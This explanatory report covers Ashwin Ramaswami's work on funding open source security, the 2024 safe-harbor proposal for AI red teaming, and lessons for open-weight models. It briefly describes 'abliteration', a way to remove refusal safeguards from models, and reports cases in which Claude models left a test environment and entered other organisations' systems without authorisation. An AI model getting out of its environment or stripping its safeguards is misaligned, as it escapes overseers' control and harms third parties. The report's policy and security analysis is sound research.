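# Ashwin Ramaswami on open source software security and its lessons for AI

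## Open source software as public infrastructure: Ramaswami's 2021 proposal

Ashwin Ramaswami is an American software engineer and lawyer who writes about the security of open source software and, since 2024, about AI. He has a computer science degree from Stanford and a law degree from Georgetown, and worked on cybersecurity and election security at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian agencies and critical infrastructure, according to Stanford University's profile page *Ashwin Ramaswami*. He is now chief technology officer and co-founder of Corridor, a startup that uses AI to help security teams fix flaws. He also worked from 2021 to 2023 for Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to *Ashwin Ramaswami* in the staff directory The Org. In December 2023 he gave up his other commitments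 to run for the Georgia State Senate, and he lost in November 2024.

Four of his texts matter most here:

- June 2021: Ramaswami's *Securing Open Source Software at the Source* (2021), a policy report for Schmidt Futures' Plaintext Group. He is its only author.
- 2024: *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which asks AI companies to protect good-faith researchers. It has 23 authors.
- 2024: *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, on AI models that anyone can download. It has 25 authors.
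- 2024: a blog post on what open source software can teach about such models, which he wrote alone.

The two AI papers have long author lists, so they reflect what a group agreed on and are poor evidence of what Ramaswami in particular thinks. The 2021 report is the best source for his own views.

### Components, maintainers and two failures

Open source software is software whose code anyone may read, use, change and share under its licence. Programmers usually build products largely out of libraries, packages of ready-made code for common jobs such as encrypting a message or keeping a log. Many libraries depend on other libraries. A product's software supply chain is all the outside components, tools and distribution channels behind it. An open source project's maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, looks after the project, decides which changes go in and publishes new versions. A vulnerability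 is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A vulnerability in a popular library is also present in every product that contains the library, including products whose owners have never heard of it.

Ramaswami's examples are Heartbleed and the Equifax breach. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a volunteer-maintained library that encrypts web traffic. A visitor could send a server a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and get back whatever was next to them in the server's memory, possibly passwords or encryption keys. The flaw exposed about 500,000 websites when it became public in 2014. Three years later, the credit reporting agency Equifax announced that intruders had taken the personal information of 147 million people. The intruders, who were members of the Chinese military, got in through Apache Struts, an open source framework for web applications. Equifax settled for $425 million.

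These cases point to different remedies. Heartbleed went unnoticed in OpenSSL for two years, and paid reviewers might have caught it. A grant to the Struts developers would not have helped prevent the Equifax theft, because they had already published a fix that Equifax failed to install.

### The argument for public money

Ramaswami starts from the premise that software depends heavily on open source. The security company Synopsys found open source components in more than 98% of the codebases it audited, and open source made up 75% of all the code in them, up from 36% in 2015. The exact shares may not hold for software that Synopsys didn't audit, but the heavy dependence is hard to dispute.

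His next premise is that much of the upkeep falls to volunteers who do not always put security first. In a 2020 survey by the Linux Foundation and a Harvard laboratory, unpaid maintainers ranked security fixes among the help they most wanted from outsiders, but outsiders had little interest in providing them. Respondents described security work in terms such as "soul-withering chore". In a 2018 survey, 44% of maintainers had never run a security audit of their own code.

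The premise that volunteers do this work needs some correction. In *Open source maintainers*, a post for the Linux Foundation, Ramaswami (2023) revisited the survey data and reported that slightly over half of respondents were paid for their open source work, by employers or others, and nearly three-quarters had full-time jobs. The premise about security still holds, since respondents spent very little time on security whether or not they were paid. The post also reports that 136 developers wrote more than 80% of the lines of code added to 50 leading packages. This evidence that much of the world's software depends on a small group would have strengthened the 2021 report.

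The 2021 report leaves the economic argument mostly implicit, in a remark that some maintainers "struggle to monetize their work". The Atlantic Council's *open source software as infrastructure* makes it explicit by distinguishing sale value, which is what a user will pay for a product that is free anyway, from use value, which is what the user gains from it. Open source software has a sale value close to nothing, but its use value can be enormous. A bank that depends on OpenSSL benefits just as much from a security audit if a rival pays for it, so every user has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

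Ramaswami concludes from this that government should help pay, as it does for roads and bridges. He argues that nobody would leave public roads solely to companies and philanthropies. The comparison works for the incentive problem, because a road open to all also has many users but nobody who would naturally pay for it. It works less well for control, because a state owns its roads and can send a crew to repair them, while a software library belongs to whoever maintains it. That maintainer may be a student in another country, who can refuse both the money and the repairs.

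The evidence also has a gap. Ramaswami reports that only two of the ten most routinely exploited vulnerabilities on CISA's 2020 list related to open source. He also cites the attacks on SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange, both closed products of well-funded companies, as a reason to worry more about projects with fewer resources. That is a fair inference, but the same attacks show that funding alone does not guarantee security. The proposal is better justified as a response to neglect, because audits of shared code cost little compared with a breach like Equifax's, yet hardly anyone has a reason to pay for them.

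### The catalogue and the two funds

The proposal has two parts, a catalogue of critical components and a way to fund them. CISA's National Risk Management Center would identify the open source components that matter most to infrastructure sectors such as energy and to essential functions of government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write guidelines for rating them, much as an existing system scores the severity of individual vulnerabilities. Other agencies and the public could consult the catalogue, as they already can the government's National Vulnerability Database. Unlike that database, which lists known flaws, the catalogue would list components that deserve attention before anyone finds a flaw in them.

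Ramaswami suggests these criteria for the ranking:

- how many people use the component, and how complex its code is
- how many full-time developers already work on it
- whether federal or local agencies and infrastructure sectors use it
- "consumption patterns": how often new versions appear, how many downloads it has and when the last one took place

Some of these measure how much damage a failure would do, and others measure how likely neglect is. Ramaswami reserves funding for projects that are "both critical and in need of support", but he gives no formula or weights for ranking them. He leaves NIST to decide, for example, whether a library with one maintainer and two million downloads should rank above one with three maintainers and two hundred million.

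The money would come through two funds, though the report does not specify a budget. An emergency fund would cover short, narrow security jobs: rewards for outsiders who find serious flaws, grants to fix a particular vulnerability, or work to harden a particular program. A strategic fund would pay for things other than code, such as security training or research into how developers choose and manage their dependencies. The agency in charge would use the catalogue to guide its priorities and publish its criteria, which applicants would show that they met.

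In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a small library converts dates typed in many styles into one standard form. Programs download it two million times a week, and a federal benefits system and several hospitals' scheduling software use it. One person maintains it in the evenings, and the last release came out fourteen months ago. Catalogue staff would notice it from download counts and agencies' records of their own software. It would score high on both use and neglect, so it would enter the catalogue near the top. The maintainer could then ask the emergency fund for $80,000 to pay for an outside audit and a part-time developer to sort bug reports for a year. The strategic fund would give the library nothing directly, but might pay for a study of why so many products rely on code with a single maintainer. A database with thirty salaried engineers would score higher on use than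 the date library but would not get a grant.

A problem arises in the second year, when the developer's contract runs out. Ramaswami models such grants on the Django Fellowship, which pays developers for continuing work on a web framework, sorting bugs and managing security releases. An emergency fund for "short-term" tasks seems poorly suited to such work. The report's conclusion calls for funding "ongoing maintenance", but neither of the two funds clearly provides it.

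### A federal center and its precedents

To run all this, Ramaswami proposed a Center for Open Source Software Infrastructure and Security, which Congress could create through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. This annual law often includes measures with little connection to the military. He suggested two possible homes for the center within the Department of Homeland Security. The department's research agency already had an open source programme and a process for making grants, while CISA's mission was closer to the center's. According to The Org's dates, he was working at CISA at the time, though a note at the front of the report says it was independent of any governmental entity.

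Ramaswami's two recommendations follow one in the March 2020 report of the bipartisan Cyberspace Solarium Commission, and he cites similar proposals from the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council as signs of wide support. That support is slightly narrower than it appears, because Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School, who wrote the Brookings article, and Trey Herr, who led the Atlantic Council report, also endorsed Ramaswami's proposal.

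Among the precedents Ramaswami cites, the European Commission's FOSSA programmes are the closest to his proposal. Between them they paid for an inventory of critical open source software and a bug bounty that led to fixes for dozens of critical or high-severity vulnerabilities, so they tested a catalogue and a fund together on a small scale. CISA's investment in Arlo, an open source tool that election officials use to audit results, is weaker evidence. The agency paid for a tool it wanted to exist, which is ordinary procurement, whereas Ramaswami was asking it to look after code that everyone already used. He also cites a 200% return on the World Bank's investment in GeoNode, a mapping project, but that figure reflects the value of new software and has no bearing on security.

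### Objections

Many people in the field think the companies that profit from open source software should pay for it. Uren (2024) blames companies in the title *Corporate Freeloading Makes Open Source Vulnerable*, and several of the experts in CyberScoop's *Open-source security is posing challenges governments can’t easily solve*, from June 2026, said much the same. They have a strong case on fairness. Ramaswami wanted public money alongside private money, and his 2023 post urges companies to train their own staff as maintainers instead of sending in code for volunteers to review. But even if companies ought to pay, each still has a reason to wait for the others, which a law can remove. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which its member states adopted in 2024, requires those who use open source in commercial products to take certain security measures. The United States has no equivalent,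 and the argument for public funding is strongest where no such duty exists.

A public list of important and neglected components might also help attackers choose targets. Most of the underlying facts are already public, since package sites show download counts and release dates, and a capable attacker can rank the components without help. The people behind the XZ Utils attack, which came to light in 2024, evidently did. Someone spent years winning the trust of an overstretched maintainer, then inserted a backdoor into a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Still, an official ranking would save less capable attackers some work, since they would be looking for components with a single tired maintainer. The U.S. Senate's *Securing Open Source Software Act of 2023* (2023) offered a reasonable compromise. It would have required CISA to publish its assessment tools and to share results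 with bodies that work on open source security, but would have let CISA decide whether to publish the data.

The strongest objection to the 2021 report is that money does not create willing maintainers. Ramaswami conceded much of this in a 2023 post. Maintainers consistently ranked making an impact, learning and creative work above pay, and 59% in one survey had considered quitting. He suggested paying outsiders to do the audits, automated testing and documentation, leaving maintainers free for the work they like. That is a better design than a plain salary, but someone with authority over the project must still read the audit and accept the fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool cURL, told CyberScoop that grants do not always lead to faster repairs. Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, wanted a neutral body with the power to hand a project to new stewards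 when its maintainer does not respond to reports of flaws. The 2021 proposal includes no such power, and the backlog of unpatched flaws that AI tools found in 2026 has made that omission more serious.

### From Log4Shell to 2026

Five months after the report came out, researchers found Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events. An attacker who could get a program to record a certain line of text, for example by typing it into a login form, could make Log4j fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. The flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board investigated and drew attention to a "thinly-resourced, volunteer-based open source community" that lacked the means for expert audits, which is close to Ramaswami's second premise. It is less clear whether his remedy would have prevented the flaw. The dangerous feature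 had been in Log4j since 2013, and an auditor might have flagged it or taken it for intended behaviour.

The episode did lead to funding for his work. In his essay *2025* (2025), Ramaswami says he drafted a January 2022 op-ed for Schmidt in *The Wall Street Journal*, "Protect Open-Source Software", and then got approval for a $2 million programme at Schmidt Futures. It funded maps of open source dependencies, policy research and direct grants to maintainers. In effect, he ran a small private version of the catalogue and the fund. He came away thinking that philanthropy pays for experiments that governments or markets can later scale up.

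In September 2022, in response to Log4Shell, Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced the Securing Open Source Software Act, which included the catalogue Ramaswami had proposed but not the fund. The bill would have required CISA to publish a method for assessing the risk of open source components, apply it at least every two years to those that federal agencies use, and rank them. Its criteria overlap with Ramaswami's on breadth of use and on the number and activity of maintainers. They also cover the code and how people build it, which his mostly did not. They include whether a component uses a memory-safe programming language (one that rules out errors of the Heartbleed kind), whether its maintainers sign their releases, and how many known flaws remain unpatched. In *The United States Securing Open Source Software Act* (2022), an explainer for the Open Source Security Foundation,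 Dolan, Osborne and Wheeler welcomed much of this but regretted that the bill seemed to omit public funding for security work on critical projects. Ramaswami contributed to the explainer.

Ramaswami has no other documented connection with the bill. Jack Cable worked on it as a Senate staffer, and no source credits Ramaswami with drafting or inspiring it.

The 2022 bill died in the Senate, as LegiScan's *Securing Open Source Software Act of 2022* (2022) records. Peters reintroduced it with Josh Hawley in March 2023, and a committee approved it, but it went no further. The Congressional Budget Office's *S. 917, Securing Open Source Software Act of 2023* (2023) estimated that the bill would cost $52 million through 2028.

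CISA moved ahead without it, publishing an Open Source Software Security Roadmap in September 2023 for fiscal years 2024 to 2026. Its goals included defining the agency's role and finding out which open source software the government uses. In March 2024 CISA promised developers more hands-on support, according to Axios' *Feds to offer new support to open-source developers* (2024). It also hired well-known open source specialists.

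Most of that capacity has since gone. CyberScoop reported that by June 2026 the specialists had left under President Trump, and there was no visible activity from a White House-led initiative on open source security. The roadmap is now in CISA's web archive, with a warning that it may be out of date. The losses extend well beyond open source, with around 1,000 workers gone from the agency, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the agency was speeding up hiring in critical areas.

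Political attention has partly shifted from who pays for open source code to who writes it. In December 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the National Cyber Director about a "critical national security risk" from state-sponsored developers of open source software, according to the law firm BakerHostetler's *Recent Inquiry from Senate Intelligence Committee Chair Puts Spotlight on Security Concerns*. CISA gave a milder assessment in July 2026, in guidance for federal agencies prompted by two executive orders. It described open source as "no more or less risky than other software", according to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*. The guidance tells agencies how to vet, patch and contribute to open source projects, but provides no money for maintainers who need audits.

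Congress did not create Ramaswami's center in the 2022 defence act or afterwards. The closest it has come is a fragment of the Peters bill included in the homeland security funding law of April 2026. It directs CISA to brief Congress on the value of something like an open source program office, the kind of unit that manages a company's use of open source. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expects them to press hard on the cuts at CISA. That could restore staff, but it would fall short of creating a fund for maintainers.

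Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which dates from 2021, gives grants to maintain open source projects. It has paid the maintainers of Log4j, among others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Digital Technology Fund to secure and sustain open source software* presented the fund as a model for the United States.

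## Protecting good-faith research: from software flaws to AI models

Public money can get more people looking for flaws in software, but it is cheaper to stop threatening those who already look for them unasked. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI companies should protect outside testers of their models, much as many software companies protect people who report security bugs. Ramaswami is the paper's fourth named author.

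### How software security came to protect outsiders

A researcher who finds a security flaw in a company's website may well have broken some rule to find it. The company can thank her or take legal action. In 2021 the state of Missouri threatened to sue a reporter who had flagged a flaw in a state website, one of several such cases that Longpre and colleagues cite. If researchers expect legal action, some of them stop reporting flaws, while criminals keep looking for flaws to exploit.

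Many organisations now publish a vulnerability disclosure policy that sets out what outsiders may test, what they must avoid and how to report a flaw. A bug bounty adds a payment for valid reports. The researcher normally agrees to keep the details private for a set period, usually 90 days. This gives the company time to fix the flaw before attackers hear of it and a deadline that encourages it to act quickly.

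Two US laws make a promise from the company valuable. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 covers anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bans getting round technical locks on copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, so a researcher who bypasses a lock to examine a program may break this law even if she copies nothing. HackerOne, which runs disclosure and bounty programmes for other companies, argues in its *Safe Harbor FAQ* that the law is unclear enough to make an explicit statement of authorisation, called a safe harbor, essential.

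The government has also loosened some restrictions. Security researchers won an exemption from section 1201, and the Copyright Office renewed it in 2024. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that class of device or service safer. Finding flaws in order to extort the owner does not count. Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is also not enough by itself for a federal charge.

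That last point is good news for anyone who tests an AI model against its maker's rules, but the policy binds only federal prosecutors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that companies could still sue and that some state anti-hacking laws are even broader than the CFAA.

### The case for covering AI models

Longpre and colleagues start from the claim that outsiders find flaws that AI companies miss. For example, independent researchers had found that safeguards could fail in less widely spoken languages. A company's safety team is unlikely to be as varied as its users, and the company may invite in outsiders it expects to get along with.

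The companies' terms of service discourage this work. The terms forbid users to elicit many kinds of harmful output, which a tester has to do, and they let the company close the account of anyone who tries. This is a strong sanction because a researcher cannot study a closed model without an account, and she cannot see what the model tells other people the way she could see posts on a social network.

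Existing safe harbors often protected researchers who reported traditional security problems, such as a way into other people's accounts, but usually not those who showed that the model wrote hate speech or misinformation. The paper concludes that companies should extend the protection to research on any behaviour that their usage policies forbid.

Its best evidence is a comparison of seven companies' published policies in early 2024:

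| Company and system | Bug bounty | Safe harbor | Explains why it blocked a user | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Partial: security and some academic safety research | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | Partial: security only, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Partial: security only, at its sole discretion | No | No |
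| Midjourney, version 6 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | No | Partial: allows stress testing, but makes no legal promise | No | No |

According to the paper's text, Google had a safe harbor and Anthropic had a bug bounty, but the paper's table lists neither. Either way, none of the seven companies clearly protected research into the full range of harmful outputs.

The evidence that these policies deter people is weaker and comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They also reported that researchers sometimes chose milder tests than the risks deserved, and that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. In a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red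 Teaming*, Longpre added that some people worried about their chances of getting a job at the companies they tested.

The paper acknowledges that its sample is skewed, because it leaves out everyone who decided not to do such research. That could make the problem look smaller than it is. On the other hand, people who have lost an account may be more willing to talk about it than people who never had trouble. The paper gives no count of either group.

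The evidence on lawsuits is even weaker. The paper's nearest example from generative AI is OpenAI's claim, in response to a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, that the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. Lawsuits were mostly a possibility that the terms of service left open, whereas losing an account was a demonstrated risk in 2024.

The paper describes only one suspension in any detail, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. He and the scientist Gary Marcus reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem": it produced images very close to copyrighted ones. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. In its terms, Midjourney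 warned users that if their knowing infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The table lists Midjourney among the three companies with an appeals process, yet the paper also cites this case as a suspension with no opportunity to appeal.

### What each side would promise

Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. In particular:

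- It makes no DMCA claim over technical protections that the researcher got round on the services covered.
- It treats the research as "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws.
- It waives any terms that would forbid the research, for that purpose only.
- If somebody else takes the researcher to court, it makes known that the research was in good faith.

Under the technical safe harbor, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts:

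- It does not limit research because the findings may hurt the company.
- It runs an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals.
- It offers a transparent appeal when it restricts an account.
- It reinstates researchers whom it has penalised for good-faith work.

The researcher in turn tests only systems the policy covers and reports flaws promptly. She keeps the details confidential for the agreed period, or for longer if releasing them would be illegal. She must not disrupt the service, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy. If she comes across other people's data, she stops, reports it and deletes her copies.

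With the legal promise in place, Midjourney could not have used its terms to sue Southen over his tests. A copyright owner could still have sued him, though Midjourney would have had to vouch for his good faith. To protect his account, he would also have needed the technical promise, which would have let him appeal and, if he won, get the account back. He might also have had to wait up to 90 days before publishing. Neither promise covers refunds.

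These protections depend on who decides what "good faith" means. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over the question. A company with that power can see the findings before deciding whether the researcher deserves protection, so researchers with embarrassing results can rely on it least. Longpre and colleagues call outside judgement the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. They want a test that a researcher could argue in court, based on whether she followed the published rules. In *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne tells the two sides to settle disagreements by looking to common best practice in security research. That is reasonable for software, but AI testing has fewer settled practices. Longpre and colleagues complain that researchers disagree on basic matters such as whether to warn a company before publishing.

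Even a company that authorises research cannot promise that the state will not prosecute the researchers. Its authorisation makes a charge of unauthorised access harder to bring, but some content is illegal to generate regardless of who asks for it or why. Wilful violations of section 1201 for commercial gain can also be crimes. The 2022 Justice Department policy helps only in part, because it defines good-faith research in terms of security flaws and may not cover a study of biased or abusive output. The paper recommends that governments issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, write protection into statute.

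### Telling researchers from abusers

Someone who wants help with a crime can also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to tell the difference. In the first, universities, nonprofits or public bodies review researchers in advance, give them access through traceable keys, and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers seeking Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues note that a company may pick only a few partners and leave out its critics. In the second, the company suspends accounts as usual but offers an appeal, ideally before an independent reviewer, with published criteria and a fixed timetable, such as 30 days.

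An appendix describes a combined approach in which researchers register their names, institutions, topics and timetable beforehand. When the company's systems flag an account, staff check whether its activity matches the registered plan, and unregistered accounts get no exemption.

This would probably screen out most impostors, but it would also have screened out Southen, an artist working alone, because one of the criteria is affiliation with a recognised research institution. He would have needed a university or nonprofit to sponsor him, or a company willing to hear appeals from people who had not registered. The proposal aims to widen participation, but its most detailed safeguard works best for people already affiliated with a university.

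One objection is that abusers will exploit the promises. The paper argues that protection depends on conduct. Anyone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure policy loses it, so an abuser gains nothing by calling himself a researcher. This works for lawsuits, which come after the event. It is less convincing for suspensions, because a company suspends an account to stop something that is still going on. If the company must first work out who the user is, he may get what he wanted before it acts. Advance review deals with that better than appeals do, but it shuts out people like Southen. The paper says that the trade-off needs more empirical study and that counterarguments need more attention than it gives them.

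### Where the comparison with software strains

Software security's promise not to punish good-faith researchers carries over to AI better than its rules about publishing. In conventional software, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, change them and ship a new version, often within the 90 days before the researcher publishes. Harmful behaviour in an AI model comes from billions of numbers set during training. Developers can train the model against the examples in a report and still not know whether close variants will trigger the same behaviour. The weakness may therefore still be there when the researcher publishes it after 90 days.

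The same flaw may also affect several companies. The paper cites *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou and others, on attacks that carry over from one model to another. A researcher who reports such a flaw to only one company leaves the others exposed, but telling them all could break her promise of confidentiality to the first. Shared software libraries such as Log4j raise the same problem, and coordinating bodies privately warn the affected vendors. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025), Longpre and others proposed similar coordination for AI, along with standard flaw reports and disclosure programmes that protect researchers and cover more than security.

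Dangerous content is harder to cover in a disclosure policy. If a model gives someone real help with making a weapon, the output that proves the flaw is itself harmful and stays harmful after the company fixes the model, so a 90-day wait doesn't solve the problem. The researcher's duties in the 2024 paper require longer secrecy only where release would be illegal, but much dangerous technical information is legal to publish. An AI disclosure policy would need a separate rule for such cases, perhaps that researchers may announce the flaw but never publish the output.

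People may also disagree about whether there is a flaw. A company told that its model's answers are politically slanted can reply that they are accurate or that the slant is intentional. Such disputes make independent research more useful, but also make it harder to agree on what counts as "good faith."

### Results since 2024

In January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the exact scope stayed unclear. This is the clearest effect of the proposal. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues then published an open letter alongside the paper, which more than 350 people signed. Ramaswami and seven others explained it in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*.

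Ramaswami did not co-write the two policy papers that followed. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) presented the idea to US policymakers in June 2024 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) went further than the original paper and said that policymakers should mandate safe harbors if companies did not adopt them. In February 2025, they still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. They credited Anthropic with a new bounty for finding general ways around its models' safeguards in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and hacking. The bounty began after the original paper came out, but this does not show that the paper caused it.

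The attempt to change copyright law failed. A petition from June 2023, which predates the paper, asked for an exemption from section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI, and the request grew to cover other harmful outputs. Longpre, but not Ramaswami, was on the panel at the April 2024 hearing, according to the transcript (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024). The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported an exemption, but the Copyright Office recommended against one, and the Librarian of Congress agreed in October 2024. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them.

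Some supporters of the petition took this as a partial win. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had wanted the office to confirm that AI testing techniques do not violate section 1201, and it read the rule as confirming this, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the office saw too little evidence that the law deterred researchers. The ruling makes the DMCA clause of the legal safe harbor seem less urgent and the technical safe harbor more urgent, since a company can close an account without relying on copyright law. Another round of exemptions is under way, and new petitions were due in August 2026, according to *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026).

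In January, HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, the closest thing to an industry standard in 2026. It gives companies a common text for authorising tests of AI systems. It covers AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as security, and builds on the Justice Department's 2022 policy, according to CyberScoop. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more testing. The text protects researchers only if the company whose system they test adopts it, so the decision still rests with each company, as it did in 2024.

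### Independent researchers and hired auditors

The White House has also backed another kind of outside check, external audits. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. It calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to receive the reports, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have not set a date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

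An auditor can be given access to internal records that outside researchers cannot see. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Researchers testing the public product under a safe harbor would not have found these cases, but an auditor might have.

But the company chooses the auditor, who reports to the company's board. The auditor's job is to assess whether existing controls work, which leaves little room to ask whether the company is worried about the right risks. The accord names risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It would not have helped Southen, because it does not list copying artists' work as a risk and Midjourney did not sign it.

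The accord also creates no legal duty, although President Trump called it morally binding. Leading AI companies made an earlier voluntary promise, at the White House in July 2023, to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. More than a year later, Klyman and colleagues judged that the companies had kept it unevenly.

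## What open source software can teach about open-weight models

A safe harbor matters because a company can close a researcher's account. Researchers don't need an account to study an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. In November 2024, Ramaswami argued that developers of these models should borrow from open source security.

### Weights, code and a disputed label

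An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model or change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

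Open-weight releases usually leave out the data and code that produced the weights, and their licences may restrict who can use them. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford policy brief that Ramaswami co-wrote, notes that Meta restricted the use of Llama 2 by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The standard definition of open source software forbids such limits.

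Many people call open-weight models "open source". In his post, Ramaswami wrote that there was "no consensus" on what "open source AI" meant, and he used the term "open foundation models" instead. At about the same time, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, approved version 1.0 of a definition for AI, as InfoQ (2024) reported. Its definition requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The developer need not publish all the data, but releasing the weights alone is not enough. Tse and colleagues still found no single agreed definition of openness in 2026.

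### Ramaswami's post and CISA's

Ramaswami's (2024) blog post for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), *How We Can Learn from Open Source Software*, summarised and built on a post that CISA's open source specialists had published that spring, but the two posts differ in important ways.

CISA's *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons* sorts harms by whether whoever runs the model wants them. Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model to summarise patients' records, and a blackmailer downloads the same model to make fake nude images of his victims. The blackmailer wants the harm he causes, but the hospital would pay to prevent its model from leaking one patient's details to another.

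CISA expected malicious deployers to get round many protections, so it also recommended other measures. Developers could filter training data so that a model never learns to make such images, and society could do more to support victims. CISA thought the best defence against cyberattacks was software that withstands common attacks. It was more hopeful about protections inside the model when the deployer wants them to work. It thought that harms the deployer doesn't want deserved as much attention as abuse.

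Ramaswami repeated this division and compared it to software, where someone can write a library to do damage or leave a serious flaw in it by accident. He left out CISA's warning that malicious deployers would bypass protections. He then drew three lessons of his own: industry, academia and government should work together, they should invest in the whole supply chain from datasets and labelling to software, and open models should be "secure by default", or safe as delivered.

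Ramaswami argues for joint work much as he earlier argued for public funding, on the grounds that everyone gains from safer shared components. He took CISA's post as evidence that government had the "resources and talent" to help. That evidence is weaker now that CISA's open source specialists have left. But cooperation continued elsewhere, and groups of organisations working together produced two of the most useful results since 2024, a system for signing models and research on filtering training data.

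Ramaswami also warned that safeguards would be expensive. He compared them to Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project to improve open source security, which had cost over $5 million "just to start" and was only addressing "the tip of the iceberg". His warning about how much work such programmes involve is fair, but Alpha-Omega's cost is a poor guide to what a safer model would cost.

### Reading and repairing

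Open source security relies partly on outsiders reading the code. Anyone who read the right lines of OpenSSL could have spotted the mistake behind Heartbleed, but a model's weights can't be read this way. On its security blog, Google (2025) called models "an uninspectable collection of weights". In the post that Ramaswami summarised, CISA likewise wrote that without the training data, users have "only a limited ability to understand, verify, or mitigate any vulnerabilities". His summary doesn't mention this, although it is probably the biggest weakness in the analogy for people who want to use a model safely.

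Calling models "uninspectable" is too strong, however. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. When they removed that part, models became much more willing to answer. The discovery helped explain how models work, but it also gave people a method, now known as "abliteration", for removing a safeguard. By contrast, a programmer who finds a flaw in code can usually submit a fix with the report.

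The analogy also assumes that users install fixes. Developers cannot recall old versions of open source software or open-weight models, and Equifax kept running a flawed version of Struts after the fix came out. But Equifax would have benefited from updating, as would a hospital whose model leaks records. Someone using a model for blackmail would be worse off with a version that refuses his requests, so he will keep the old one.

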